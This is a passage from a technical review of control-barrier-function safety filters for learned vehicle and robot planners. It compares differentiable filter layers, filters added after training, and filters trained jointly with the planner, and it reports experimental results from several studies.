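Adding the layer late quadrupled the largest error, and adding the fixed filter made the car fail the manoeuvre. The late layer held the car's yaw rate to 14.1°/s, while the other two working versions reached 24 to 26°/s, so the car probably could not turn quickly enough to follow the path. Missing the path in an emergency lane change is itself dangerous, though no barrier in this layer measures the distance to an obstacle.

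Compared with the planner alone, joint training cut the largest tracking error by a quarter but made the car slide more. The comparison does not include a count of constraint violations. In milder tests on unfamiliar paths, the jointly trained car had a mean lateral error of 2.0 cm, against 3.6 cm for a model predictive controller, with about twice the sideslip. The paper treats higher sideslip as use of the car's dynamic potential, but it also leaves less margin if the grip estimate is wrong.

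### How much came from differentiability?

The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of passing gradients through the layer. A differentiable QP and an ordinary one with the same settings return the same control, so without joint training, the gap between the fixed filter and the differentiable layer must come from their settings or construction. The fixed filter used a barrier gain of 5 and a tyre reserve of 0.15, but the paper lists no corresponding values for the differentiable layer.

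In the jointly trained version, very little of the learning signal passed through the QPs. Only the loss on the slack variables sent a gradient through them. The loss on the corrected steering sequence had a weight of zero. Another training term pulled steering towards the corrected values, but it treated them as a fixed target and sent no gradient through the correction, much as in Cao and Borrelli's method. The network can output the layer's gains, tyre reserve and weights, but the part that does so was frozen in the reference configuration.

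That loss had a weight of 0.0000001. Its influence was somewhat greater than the weight suggests, because tyre slack is measured in newtons and can be large. But slack is almost zero whenever the QPs can meet their constraints, so the gradient can matter only when a constraint goes unmet. Most of the improvement probably came from the direct losses on the proposal and the longer training. Repeating the second stage without the slack loss would show whether it did.

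Cinun and Hu (2026) ran a cleaner test in *SAFTER*. They used soft actor-critic to train a simulated four-legged robot to navigate among obstacles, with a filter that checks whether the robot could still stop safely. The filter has a closed-form solution, and the critic scores the executed controls. They trained two versions that corrected proposals with the same filter. One used the exact derivative of the correction, and the other replaced it with the identity matrix, which passes the critic's gradient to the proposal as if the filter had changed nothing.

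They then tested the planners on three unfamiliar maps, each less like the training maps than the last. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal. They had trained some versions with an added reward term that discouraged corrections.

| Gradient | Discourages corrections | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | yes | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| Identity | yes | 89.8% | 41.6% | 6.2% |
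| Exact | no | 95.6% | 94.4% | 76.2% |
| Identity | no | 76.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% |

The stopped-car example gives a likely explanation. If the critic has learned that faster is better, its slope at the executed speed of 10 m/s is positive. The exact derivative turns this slope into zero, so a proposal of 15 m/s doesn't change. The identity matrix leaves the slope unchanged, so each update raises the proposal further above the fixed cap. Discouraging corrections should counteract this drift. It helped the identity version on every map, but helped the exact-derivative version only on the map closest to training.

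The effect is large, but the experiment compares a correct gradient with an incorrect one. It doesn't test putting the filter in the environment, which beat a plain differentiable layer on three of Markgraf and colleagues' four tasks. An engineer who builds the filter into the policy should differentiate it correctly, but these results don't show that building it in is better than leaving it in the environment.

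Cinun and Hu's planner succeeded in 95.1% of runs on the training maps with its filter switched off, compared with 99.7% with it on. A planner trained through a differentiable filter can therefore keep most of its ability without the filter, at least in familiar surroundings.

### Corrections that lead to unfamiliar states

A safety filter added after training can fail even when each correction is small and safe, because the corrections take the planner to states its training never covered. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* documents this for robot arms that learned from human demonstrations recorded without a safety filter. The planners were diffusion policies, which refine random noise step by step into a short sequence of actions.

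In one task, a real robot arm sorted blocks while a person reached into the same area. The arm succeeded in 77% of 30 trials without a filter and 43% with a control barrier function (CBF) filter. Plots of the arm's path show the filter pushing it away from the person and out of the region that the demonstrations covered, and the planner often failed to recover. On three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, average success fell from 70% without the filter to 4% with it.

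The researchers' alternative slows the arm along its intended path instead of pushing it aside. Before each short step, the filter checks whether the arm could take it and still stop before anyone could be in the way. If not, the arm carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check. The success rate was 80% in the sorting task and about 70% in simulation, roughly the same as without a filter.

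This worked partly because the planner received camera images and joint angles but not the arm's speed, so its inputs looked the same whether the arm moved slowly or quickly along a familiar path. A driving planner usually does receive the car's speed, so a car doing 6 m/s where it had always done 10 would be in an unfamiliar state even on the right path. Braking along the path also can't get a car around a parked vehicle, and the researchers say stationary obstacles would need replanning.

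When a layer adjusts several controls, the weights in the QP affect how far the car strays from the states the planner was trained on. Weights that favour braking over steering keep the car on the planner's path, whereas steering takes it off. This is a reason to favour braking when adding a layer to a finished planner, but it doesn't apply if the planner will train with the layer.

### Getting stuck behind an obstacle

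Corrections can also cancel the planner's control completely. If a robot heads straight for a goal behind a round pillar, the planner's proposed control at the pillar's edge points directly into the pillar. The filter removes that component, which is the entire control, so the robot stays safe but stands still.

A resting point away from the goal matters little if a slight sideways nudge would free the robot. With some controllers, though, the point is stable, and the robot gets stuck there from a whole region of starting positions. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) removed such traps by optimising the controller, the gain and the filter's weights together on simulated trajectories. With five elliptical obstacles in a walled area, the original design had three stable resting points and one unstable one. After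 joint optimisation, all the remaining ones were unstable, and every sampled trajectory reached the goal.

The experiments cover a point moving in a plane under a linear controller, where a single round obstacle always leaves at least one resting point. A neural planner is harder to analyse, and joint training doesn't reliably prevent such stops. In the ABNet study, the jointly trained BarrierNet stopped in front of the obstacle in most runs.

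### The same filter in training and on the road

The simplest way to avoid a mismatch is to train with the filter that will run later. Wu and colleagues tested this in their game between four-legged robots, where a robot that breaks a safety rule loses at once. They trained four planners without a filter: one whose training episodes ended at each violation, one with a fixed penalty, one with a limit on expected violations (CPO), and one with an adaptive penalty. They then added the learned filter that their own method had used throughout training. Each cell gives the rate before and after adding the filter.

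| Training | Equal roles: wins | Equal roles: safe games | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: safe games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at violation | 56.0 → 51.3% | 84.2 → 87.6% | 68.1 → 46.0% | 69.7 → 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 → 53.5% | 75.9 → 89.2% | 51.4 → 41.6% | 68.9 → 76.6% |
| Limit on violations | 37.6 → 40.5% | 65.3 → 84.3% | 22.3 → 30.6% | 46.9 → 71.4% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2 → 44.6% | 69.1 → 91.5% | 63.0 → 49.5% | 67.6 → 75.7% |
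| Same filter throughout | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |

When both robots had equal roles, adding the filter late made every planner safer, by up to 22.4 points, but changed its win rate by no more than 7.4 points. Since a violation loses the game, the safer planners should have won more often. Wu and colleagues explain that these planners keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter intervenes often and disrupts their play.

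The results were worse when one robot attacked and the other defended. The strongest of the four planners won 22 points less often and became no safer. Only the planner with a limit on violations improved in both win rate and safety, and it had started from a very low base.

The theorem by Oh and colleagues doesn't cover a filter that the designer tightens, loosens or replaces after training.

A late filter can still be worth adding. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) reports a test in which a simulated robot had to cross a crowd.

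With 20 obstacles, adding a CBF filter at run time raised the success rate from 80.6% to 89.2% for an ordinary planner and from 84.4% to 90.2% for one trained with a barrier-based reward. Every run in this test ended in either success or a collision, so preventing a collision usually produced a success. In the touchdown game, by contrast, winning depends on moving fast close to the limits, where the filter intervenes most.

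With the filter on, the robot still collided in about a tenth of the crowd runs. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* attributes these collisions to constraints that conflict under the robot's control limits and to errors from running the filter in discrete steps. Training a planner with the filter would not remove either cause, but the planner might learn to avoid situations where they arise.

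### Replacing the filter or the planner

In the methods so far, the filter exists before the planner trains. *FAITH* covers the case in which both learn at once. One network estimates the worst future harm that would follow from an action, and a second network, the filter, outputs a correction. Its loss is:

‖u − p‖² + λ max(Q(x, u) + δ, 0)

Here p is the proposal, u is the corrected action, Q is the predicted harm (positive if unsafe), and δ is a safety margin. The filter barely changes the proposals at first. As training proceeds, λ grows and the filter puts more weight on safety. The planner learns from the task reward alone while the filter corrects its actions, so it has to adapt as the filter changes.

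The researchers varied this arrangement on a simulated car that earns reward for circling inside a restricted area.

| Version | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and filter trained together | 19.2 | 100% |
| Planner trained without the filter's corrections | 9.0 | 98.4% |
| New planner trained with the finished filter | 18.5 | 100% |
| Finished planner, filter replaced by a search | 18.8 | 96.9% |

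Training the planner without the filter's corrections reduced the return by more than half. It may also have made the filter slightly worse, because the planner proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the filter's training data.

The new planner did about as well as the original, so a planner and filter need not be trained together from the start. In this system, the filter encodes enough of the safety knowledge to work with a new planner, provided that the new planner is trained with the filter.

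Replacing the filter network with the search is a milder test of changing the filter after the planner is trained, because the search applies nearly the same rule as the network. It samples 1,025 actions and picks the closest one that is safe according to the harm estimate. The planner kept almost all of its return. The small loss of safety probably comes from the search itself, and a filter with a different rule could disrupt the planner much more.

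A carmaker that keeps the filter separate could update the planner without retraining the filter. This is harder with BarrierNet when one network outputs both the planner's proposal and the filter's gains, because changing the planner also changes the gains.
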